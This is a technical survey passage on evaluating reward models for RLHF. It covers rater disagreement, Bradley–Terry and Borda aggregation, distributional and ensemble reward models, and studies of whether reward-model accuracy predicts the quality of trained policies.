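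Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives directly by having AI judges choose from lists of three answers. A near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it copied, as in Debreu's example, but the effect was small. When they pooled the choices over prompts, the log-odds shifted by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). The shift within individual prompts was smaller, and was clear for only two of the four judges.

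### What human raters prefer

The available tests on people use Chatbot Arena, where the items are language models and the votes come from many users with different prompts. In a case study of these votes, Xing found a cyclic part in the log-odds that is larger than sampling noise would produce, so no set of scores can fully reproduce the log-odds.

Bakshi and colleagues looked for the source of the misfit in 1.8 million votes. They suspected that users judge related language models more decisively, since near-copies differ in only a few details and the vote depends on those. To test this, they multiplied the score gap by a factor $k$ that depends on how the two language models are related:

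$$\text{log-odds}(i \succ j) = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)$$

Unrelated models have $k = 1$. The estimate was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from one company. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which works like the chi-square statistic above, was 177.6 on 3 degrees of freedom. The votes varied more than independent votes should, but the statistic was still 104 after correcting for this.

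Across the three estimates, the effect is larger for more closely related models, which makes the explanation more convincing. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also showed the effect, with factors of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. The size of the effect is less certain, because these estimates leave out ties, which are more common between related models. Counting all ties reduces the factor for versions of one model from 1.37 to 1.21. Users may also differ in their tastes for features that related models share, and the votes can't show how much of the effect comes from this rather than from similarity itself.

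The finding also counts against limited attention as the main reason for the misfit. If users struggled to notice differences between nearly identical answers, votes on those pairs would be closer to even than the scores imply, but they are further from even.

Since $k$ is always positive, it makes majorities larger or smaller but never reverses them. The votes break the zero-sum rule, and may break strong transitivity, but this misfit leaves the ranking intact. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. More flexible models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better. One score per model therefore seems to be a good approximation for ranking language models, although it misstates the odds between related models.

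Reward models could have a similar problem, because developers often compare two responses from the same policy, which tend to be nearly identical. If a factor of 1.37 applied there, a quality gap of 1 would produce an 80% majority between two such responses but only a 73% majority between responses from unrelated models. Adjusting $\tau$ couldn't correct this, because the distortion depends on the pair. Bakshi and colleagues present this problem only as a hypothesis, since a reward model scores one response to one prompt, while the scores in their study are averages over many prompts.

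Nobody appears to have published a test of whether human votes on individual responses obey the zero-sum rule. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The human votes for MT-Bench may be the closest substitute. *OSCAR* (2026) builds a reference ranking from 1,689 of them, on answers by six language models to 80 prompts. This is about 1.4 votes for each pair of answers, far too few for a chi-square test on any one prompt. But because the same six models answered every prompt, a developer could label each answer by its model and check whether the cycles among any three models mostly run in one direction. If nearly every pair has a vote, 80 prompts should be enough to detect a cycle as strong as the one between A, B and C.

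## What if raters disagree with each other, or with themselves?

Pooled votes can break the zero-sum rule even when every rater follows it, so an analyst who finds a misfit needs to know why the votes split. Suppose a reward model gives the higher-scoring response in each pair a 70% chance, and that response does win 70% of the votes. There are at least three explanations:

- Raters are inconsistent. Each of them would pick the higher-scoring response 70% of the time if asked about the same pair again and again.
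- Raters differ. In every pair, 70% of them always pick the higher-scoring response and the other 30% never do.
- The reward model misses a feature. Raters agree on every pair, but in 30% of pairs they all prefer the lower-scoring response, perhaps because the other one contains a factual error that the network doesn't pick up.

When each pair gets one anonymous vote, all three produce the same data, in which 70% of the votes go to the higher-scoring response. Further votes can distinguish them.

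| Measurement | Raters are inconsistent | Raters differ | A feature is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the higher-scoring response | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Same rater gives the same answer twice | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Two raters agree on a pair | 58% | 58% | 100% |
| How often each rater sides with the reward model | 70% | 100% or 0% | 70% |

The 58% is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, the chance that two independent votes match. The unanimity check uses votes from several raters on one pair. Such votes can expose a missing feature, but the analyst can't use them to tell whether raters are inconsistent with themselves or differ from each other. To distinguish the two, the analyst can ask the same rater about the same pair again or keep rater identities. Keeping identities works even with one vote per pair, if each rater judges many pairs and has tastes that carry over from one pair to the next.

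Real votes mix all three. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to measure the stable differences between raters on a single pair. Let $q$ be the probability that a particular rater prefers response A, which may vary from rater to rater. Then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where $D_{\text{diff}}$ is how often two different raters disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often a rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. If A gets 70% of the votes, two raters disagree 42% of the time. If raters contradict themselves 30% of the time, the variance of $q$ is 0.06. That is what we would see if half of the raters chose A about 95% of the time and the other half about 45%. The formula assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Raters who remember what they said will tend to repeat it, which makes the differences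 between raters look larger than they are.

Raters who are forced to choose may also see no difference and pick at random. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test based on anonymous forced choices can distinguish this from the other kinds of disagreement, however many votes it uses. Letting raters declare a tie solves the problem. The remedy depends on the kind of disagreement. More votes will average out inconsistency, but if raters consistently disagree with each other, the developer has to decide whose preferences count.

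### How consistent are raters?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often raters agree with themselves. Its 87 participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

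These figures are rough. The 75 comparisons came from only ten people, and even if they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79%. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 32% of preferences that weren't repeated may have changed to a tie instead of reversing. Consistency also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated score was within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a more lenient standard than repeating a preference, but similarity is probably also easier to judge.

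Far more data exist on agreement between raters. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has verdicts from two crowdworkers and two screened experts on each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

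Jha attributes this to which raters were hired, but raters' inconsistency alone could explain it. If every rater in both groups had an 82% chance of picking the better response, two unanimous groups would still contradict each other about 9% of the time. The win rates of the six language models in the dataset are better evidence of a stable difference between the groups. They shifted by about 1.9 percentage points when Jha switched from experts to crowdworkers, while chance would produce shifts of roughly 1 point with this many comparisons. The ranking of the six models didn't change, but a reward model learns from the individual verdicts, not the ranking.

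Published agreement figures vary widely, mostly because researchers process the votes differently before calculating agreement. The usual statistic is weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Dataset | Weighted kappa | Treatment of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.268 | All votes |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.389 | Preferences inferred from raters' scores |
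| HelpSteer3-Preference | 0.890 | Three most similar votes per pair, with the most divided pairs removed |

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports the two lower figures. The highest, 0.890, comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five votes on each pair and published 40,476 pairs. They credit the high agreement partly to careful recruitment and partly to their filtering. Keeping only the three most similar votes on each pair can raise agreement a great deal by itself. With two options and five votes, at least three votes always match, so agreement after filtering would be perfect even if every vote were random. The effect is weaker on the six-step scale their raters used, but 0.890 still doesn't measure how often raters agree.

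Quality control can also change the votes. For the helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after reviewers checked the annotations. The checks may have removed mistakes, or honest differences of opinion. *TaP* (2025) measured simple percentage agreement and found that raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, above the 60–75% range it uses for comparison.

Few public datasets allow the checks in the first table. Jha points out that no two people in PRISM judged the same pair, and that HelpSteer2 omits rater identities. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs, may be the most useful exception for studying split votes. A developer could run the unanimity check on these votes without hiring raters. The same study found that reward models' scores track human ratings less well when the responses are close in quality or the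 raters disagree.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict individual votes. For each pair, let $m$ be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the more popular response. The best possible reward model always scores that response higher, so its accuracy is the average of $m$ over pairs. Two raters agree on a pair with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. If their average agreement is $a$, the ceiling lies in the range

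$$a \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The upper end of the range applies when all pairs are equally difficult, and the lower end when every pair is either unanimous or a toss-up. With 68% agreement, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%. If raters split 80–20 on every pair, agreement is 68% and the ceiling is 80%. If 36% of pairs are unanimous and 64% are toss-ups, agreement is still 68%, but the ceiling falls to 68% because nobody can predict the toss-ups better than chance.

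| Agreement between two votes | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60–72% |
| 68% | 68–80% |
| 75% | 75–85% |
| 80% | 80–89% |

Agreement between different raters limits the accuracy of a standard reward model, because its input doesn't identify the rater. The limit for a personalised model is a rater's agreement with their own earlier answers, which is usually higher. The memory study's reward model took the participant's stored facts as an input and predicted 72.8% of clear preferences. Participants repeated 73.9% of such preferences, which puts the limit between 74% and 85%. The model could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below its limit.

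Testing against the majority of several votes raises the accuracy ceiling, but only where raters lean one way. If every pair splits 80–20, a perfect reward model's accuracy rises from 80% against single votes to 94% against the majority of five. If the test set mixes unanimous pairs and toss-ups so that accuracy against single votes is 68%, it stays at 68% against the majority. Removing divided pairs from the test set also raises the ceiling, so accuracies on filtered and unfiltered data aren't comparable. The ceiling is also the natural reference point for measuring a model's completeness, the share of the predictable variation in choices that it captures.

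### A majority that loses

A rater's inconsistency makes votes harder to predict, but with enough data it need not distort the ranking, whereas stable differences between raters can. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that influences a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. Maximum likelihood matches each response's predicted number of wins to its actual number, so when every pair has the same number of votes, responses with more wins get higher scores, as in Xing's example.

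Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and no rater ever contradicts their own ranking.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count. The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. With $\tau = 0.1$, a policy that started equally likely to produce A and B would end up producing B about 21 times as often as A.

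This result is defensible, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40%. The role of C is harder to defend. If raters had compared only A and B, A would score 0.41 higher than B and the policy would produce A about 58 times as often, so including C changes which of the other two wins, even though hardly anyone wants C. The majority could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's count to 0.4, below A's 0.6.

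The theorem assumes unlimited data, a score for each response that can vary independently of the others, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Many preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt, so there are no other comparisons within the prompt to average over, and the response that most raters prefer gets the higher score. Borda-like averaging can still arise across prompts, because the network has to give similar responses similar scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, which trains no separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

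Votes also don't record how much each rater cares. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to 80% of users by one unit and raises it for the other 20% by ten, the average user gains 1.2 units, but 80% of the votes go against mentioning it. *The Sign Estimator* describes a related distortion, in which the standard fit gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

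Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They do find that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's value, under a mild condition on the noise. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide raters more than others.

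### Giving each response a range of scores

Distributional preference learning tries to detect such responses. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some raters love and others hate gets a large $\sigma$, which pulls its predicted win rates towards 50%. A summary for the whole dataset is

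$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

with the variance taken over responses. A low $r^2$ suggests that hidden context matters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons, where some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected that the combined data mixed two criteria. A second version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The first version's value for the combined data is the same as the second's for the harmlessness data alone, so $r^2$ means little on its own but is useful for comparing datasets under the same version.

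A low $r^2$ also doesn't show that raters differ from each other. If every response has the same $\sigma$, the formula reduces to the Thurstone model, and $r^2$ falls whenever votes are close to even, including when raters are merely inconsistent with themselves. The developer still needs repeated votes to find the cause.

The distributions can be useful even without a diagnosis. Using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the researchers checked whether each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A standard reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of the prompts. The second version did so for 32% when the researchers compared average scores, but for 13% when they compared scores at the first percentile, which penalises answers that divide opinion. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, two points below the standard model's.

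### Identifying types of rater

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one two-way choice per rater isn't enough to recover the hidden groups, even with infinitely many raters. For example, if half of the raters like detail and the other half dislike it equally strongly, votes on every pair would split 50–50, as if everyone had tossed a coin.

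Asking raters to choose among three responses can distinguish disagreement between raters from random choice. Suppose the responses are terse, medium and detailed, and each rater's score changes by 3 at each step, rising with detail for some raters and falling for the rest. The medium response is almost nobody's favourite, so it wins about 5% of the time, compared with a third if raters chose at random. Raters only need to pick the best response, not rank the other two.

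The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, says that such choices determine the full distribution of raters' tastes if these conditions hold:

- Each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features, and raters differ only in the weights.
- Given those weights, each rater chooses by the Plackett–Luce formula.
- The weights are independent of the prompts and responses that the rater sees.
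- The features vary enough, in every direction around zero, to separate one taste from another.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet. Users of Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so their tastes and prompts are probably related. Near-copies are also a problem, because they can split votes in ways that look like differences in taste.

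Many two-way choices from each identified rater would also work, but each rater must judge at least as many different pairs as there are features. The smallest LLaMA model has 4,096 last-layer features, so each rater would have to judge at least 4,096 pairs. The approach is feasible with five or ten hand-picked features.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested two-way and three-way choices on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice. Policies trained on three-way choices predicted the preferences of both opposite types 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% for policies trained on two-way choices. Policies trained with the true types known reached 76% and 77%, so preferences that are identifiable in theory can still be hard to learn.

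### Matching the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid having to find the true groups. They train an ensemble of reward models and ask that, for each pair, the weighted share of reward models that score A higher should equal the share of raters who prefer A. They call this pairwise calibration, and measure the error by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat p - p^*\right)^2\right]$$

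where $\hat p$ is the ensemble's share and $p^*$ the raters'. In the example with A, B and C, two reward models are enough for a perfect match, one ranking A, B, C with a weight of 0.6 and the other ranking B, C, A with a weight of 0.4.

The ensemble can be small even when there are many raters. If we drew $k$ raters at random and copied their preferences exactly, the expected squared error would be at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 reward models, the typical gap between $\hat p$ and $p^*$ would be at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly matching ensemble in general, even for a single prompt with the exact split known for every pair. They instead add reward models one at a time, training each on the errors that remain.

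On four datasets, just two to four reward models together had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve. This comparison overstates the ensemble's advantage because it treats the single reward model as predicting that every rater prefers the higher-scoring response, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can predict a 70–30 split exactly. The ensemble's clearer advantage is that each of its reward models can be used to train a separate policy, so one of those policies can still give the answer a minority prefers.

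The error is also hard to interpret when there are few votes per pair. Four votes on an evenly divided pair will often split 3–1 or 4–0, so even a perfect ensemble would have a measured error of 0.0625 on such pairs, or a typical gap of 25 points. This added error is the same for every ensemble tested on the same data, so it doesn't affect which one looks best.

A larger concern is that Halpern and colleagues assume every rater has fixed preferences. If raters split evenly on a pair because each one chooses at random, a calibrated ensemble will contain some reward models that firmly favour one response and some that firmly favour the other, and the policies trained on them will differ without reflecting any real difference between raters. Asking some of the raters to judge the same pairs again would show how much of the disagreement is random.

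## Does a reward model that fits better train a better language model?

All the checks so far compare a reward model with raters' choices. Developers care about those choices mainly because the reward model will be used to train a policy, so they need to know whether a better-fitting reward model produces a better policy. Psychologists ask a similar question about the predictive validity of aptitude tests, which is whether applicants with higher scores do better in the job.

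To test whether reward models that fit better train better policies, researchers measure the fit of several reward models, train a policy on each with the same recipe, and correlate fit with policy quality. Each data point requires training a policy in full, so these studies are small.

### Letting people judge the policies

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) were the first to run this test with human votes on the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 12 metrics in 12 domains. Seven domains together contain 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers by 20 language models. The other five are standard test sets whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each prompt.

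| Data | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | Accuracy | Agreement with individual votes, leaving out ties |
| Human votes | Spearman and Kendall correlations | Agreement with users' ranking of the 20 language models |
| Human votes | Row-wise Pearson correlation | Agreement with the win rates between language models |
| Human votes | Separability, confidence agreement, Brier score | Uncertainty and overconfidence about which language model is better |
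| Checkable answers | Accuracy, area under the ROC curve | How well the scores separate correct from incorrect responses |
| Checkable answers | Highest score, final score, error | Success at picking a correct response from up to 32 |

The experiment to find out which metrics matter used nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, each reward model labelled the response it scored highest "chosen" and a response from a random lower rank "rejected". Direct preference optimisation on these pairs produced nine policies, one for each reward model. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three models without this training, not knowing which model had written each response.

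The best policy had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. The original Llama model scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly lower than that, but within the margin of error, so users could detect no benefit from training those four on a highly rated reward model. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

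Accuracy on the human votes predicted these results best, and the benchmark's overall correlation with them reached 0.77. The Spearman and Kendall correlations were almost useless as predictors, which Frick and colleagues suggest is because they aggregate too much. A reward model could rank the 20 language models perfectly by recognising their styles and still be unable to tell which of two responses by the same language model is better. The policies here learned only from pairs of that kind. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

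A reward model's accuracy in its weakest domains predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. This makes sense if a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak, but nine reward models are too few to establish a difference that small. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The paper also reports correlations for 74 combinations of metric and domain. If these were independent and unrelated to the results, the highest would still typically be about 0.75. They overlap heavily, which makes such a high correlation less likely to arise by chance, but the finding that accuracy has some relation to the results is much better supported than the figure of 0.77.

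### Picking a response and training a policy

A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' scores on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, with how well the models performed in both training and best-of-n sampling.

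In the test of best-of-n sampling, one language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it selected. Quality means correctness in the benchmark and most of the tasks, so the result mainly shows that reward models that are good at identifying correct answers in the benchmark are also good at it in other tasks. It is less informative about tone or helpfulness.

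They then trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60.3, the level direct preference optimisation had reached on the same preference data. Benchmark scores could be used to identify poor reward models but not to rank the decent ones.

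Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly improved the policy, the language model being trained. Their developers had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy came from Tulu 3, a different series of models trained from the same Llama base. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

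Best-of-16 sampling and PPO can give different results because they use the reward model differently. Best-of-16 sampling picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses from the unchanged language model, so it depends only on the order of the scores and can't make any response more than 16 times as probable. PPO has no such limit and depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. It also keeps changing the responses that the reward model scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that three types of reward model performed about equally well in best-of-n sampling, but two of them quickly degraded the policy under PPO.

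Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, posted slightly before Frick and colleagues' study, found a smaller difference between the two uses. They trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model in turn then served as the gold reward, the trusted measure of quality, for judging the other nine. This gave 90 pairs without any human votes. The measure of success was

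$$\frac{\text{gain in gold reward from training on the other reward model}}{\text{gain in gold reward from training on the gold reward itself}}$$

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO.

How well accuracy predicted success also depended on the test pairs. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted success with best-of-n sampling, while accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling response best predicted success with PPO. PPO pushes the policy further, so it needs a reward model that can still tell good responses apart, and a test set full of obviously bad answers won't measure that ability.

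### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Part of the problem is that accuracy ignores the sizes of the gaps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be a much slower teacher than an inaccurate one. Suppose a policy is equally likely to produce three responses:

| Response | Gold reward | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
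|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The accurate reward model ranks all three correctly. The less accurate one swaps B and C, so it orders only two of the three pairs correctly.

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. In the simplest version, each response has its own adjustable weight, which changes at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

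where $\pi(y)$ is the response's probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. Under the accurate reward model, the average is 0.01. A's weight rises at a rate of 0.003, C's falls equally slowly and B's doesn't move. Under the less accurate one, the average is 0.4, A's weight rises at 0.2, and B's and C's fall at 0.13 and 0.07. The gold reward initially grows 40 times as fast with the less accurate reward model, because it clearly separates the best response from the others.

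Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\text{(reward variance)}^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

In the example, a developer could multiply the accurate model's scores by 50, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But a single multiplier can't fix a reward model that separates responses well on some prompts and barely on others. A reward model may also separate one policy's responses well but not another's, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

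They tested this on a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in gold reward |
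|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

These correlations describe the gain after one pass through the prompts. The negative ones depend heavily on the sixth reward model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. They also point out that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with the gain. Even so, the experiment confirms that the effect occurs in a real language model. Early on, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

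High variance doesn't help if the scores are inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward for every policy. But it was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise to match.

### Newer predictors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on accuracy with a "harm-aware" version that ignores errors that shouldn't harm the policy. Policy gradient methods move a policy away from responses that score below its current average. If a reward model wrongly prefers one response to another, but the overrated response still scores below that average, the policy will generally avoid it anyway, so harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the mistake.

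Some reward model errors can help training. Suppose the best response has a gold reward of 1 but is rare, a mediocre one has 0.8 and is common, and all others have −1. A policy trained on the gold reward first concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but all the correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative. These results are the strongest evidence against choosing a reward model by accuracy, because the 13 reward models had a wide range of benchmark scores and the researchers repeated each training run three times.

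*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher correlations for its benchmark, MRMBench, which ignores the reward and examines the network's last-layer features. The researchers keep the reward model fixed and train a simple classifier on those features to recognise whether a response is harmful, then do the same for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If a classifier succeeds, the features contain information about that property.

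They then trained one policy with PPO on each of ten reward models. On all six dimensions, the classifier's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate. But the ten reward models came from only two base models and five amounts of training data, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons. Any measure that improves with more data or a larger base model would also correlate with win rate, so the experiment can't show that probing is better than a simpler measure. A network can also contain information about harm without using it in the score.

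Generative reward models write an explanation before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two that were almost equally accurate, at 74.7% and 74.1% on one benchmark. The policy trained on the first collapsed, while the policy trained on the second kept improving. When the first reward model gave the right verdict, its explanation failed to match a reference explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for the second. For example, the first model might correctly prefer an empathetic answer but give its bullet points as the reason.

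Lai and colleagues therefore count a verdict as correct only if its explanation also matches a reference explanation. This stricter score had a correlation of 0.92–0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with only 0.22–0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Most of the difference comes from the collapsed run. Among the six other policies, whose results the paper lists in full, the correlations are 0.81–0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65–0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Predicting a collapse is valuable, but one collapse is little evidence for a general claim. The method also relies on Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference explanations and judge the matches.

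*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy. In its experiments, the reward model's size was a better guide. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results, while one with 7 billion improved the policy's scores mainly by making its responses longer.

### Few reward models and many recipes

| Study | Reward models | Training method | Judge of the policies | Correlation with policy quality |
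|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Direct preference optimisation | Chatbot Arena users | Up to 0.77 overall |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | Accuracy: 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Task benchmarks | Accuracy: levels off |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Policy gradient | Another reward model | Reward variance: 0.83 |
| Huo and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Win rates on test prompts | Probing: above 0.8 |
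| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Task benchmarks | Accuracy with explanation: 0.92–0.96 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Policy gradient | Another reward model | Harm-aware accuracy: below 0.4 |

An experiment needs about 29 independent reward models to detect a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power. None of these experiments has more than 17, and many of the reward models share a base model or training data, so they provide less information than the same number of independent models would.

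Small samples also make it easy to conclude too much from a difference between benchmarks. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results (p = 0.036), against 0.63 for RewardBench 2 (p = 0.067). The paper concludes that PRMB gives a more reliable signal, partly because of its lower p-value. But the p-values imply a sample of nine reward models, and swapping two of them in one ranking could produce the whole difference in correlation.

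The range of quality among the reward models matters as much as their number, because a correlation is harder to find when the models are similarly good. Frick and colleagues chose nine good ones, while Huo and colleagues deliberately varied the amount of training data eightfold. In Malik and colleagues' results with PPO, accuracy separated the poor reward models from the rest but not the decent ones from each other. Accuracy will probably help a developer choosing among five well-regarded reward models less than most of the published correlations suggest.

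Using another reward model as the judge saves money, but the judge may share the faults of the reward models under test. If ArmoRM overrates long answers, it will also overrate a policy that learned to pad its responses. Votes from Chatbot Arena users avoid this problem, though the users have biases of their own. But Frick and colleagues' reward models only labeled responses from the original Llama model, a setup closer to best-of-n sampling than to PPO. How well accuracy predicts human votes on policies trained with PPO is still unknown.

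### Do the statistical checks predict anything?

Of the earlier checks, only calibration has been tested directly in this way, and it predicted the language model's success poorly. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, expected calibration error had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with success in best-of-n sampling and 0.06 with success under PPO. On the same data, with five responses per prompt, the correlations for accuracy reached 0.66 and 0.67. Thies and colleagues found that calibration tracks benchmark accuracy, but that evidently isn't enough to make it a good predictor of the language model's success.

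The failure is easy to explain, because scores on the wrong scale spoil calibration but need not harm the policy. Here the scale couldn't affect which response won in best-of-n sampling. It also couldn't affect which policy was best under PPO, because Wen and colleagues set the penalty for leaving the reference policy to zero. Their reward models also differed only in how many randomly chosen labels they had flipped. Random flips mostly blur the scores, whereas the errors that should worry a developer are systematic, such as a preference for length.

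Frick and colleagues' metrics for human votes included the Brier score and two other measures of confidence, but none of the three predicted the results as well as accuracy did. But they calculated these measures from comparisons of whole language models, so the result is weak evidence about a Brier score for individual votes. Reward variance did predict results, but it isn't a measure of fit because it doesn't involve human choices. A reward model that assigned widely spread scores at random would have high reward variance.

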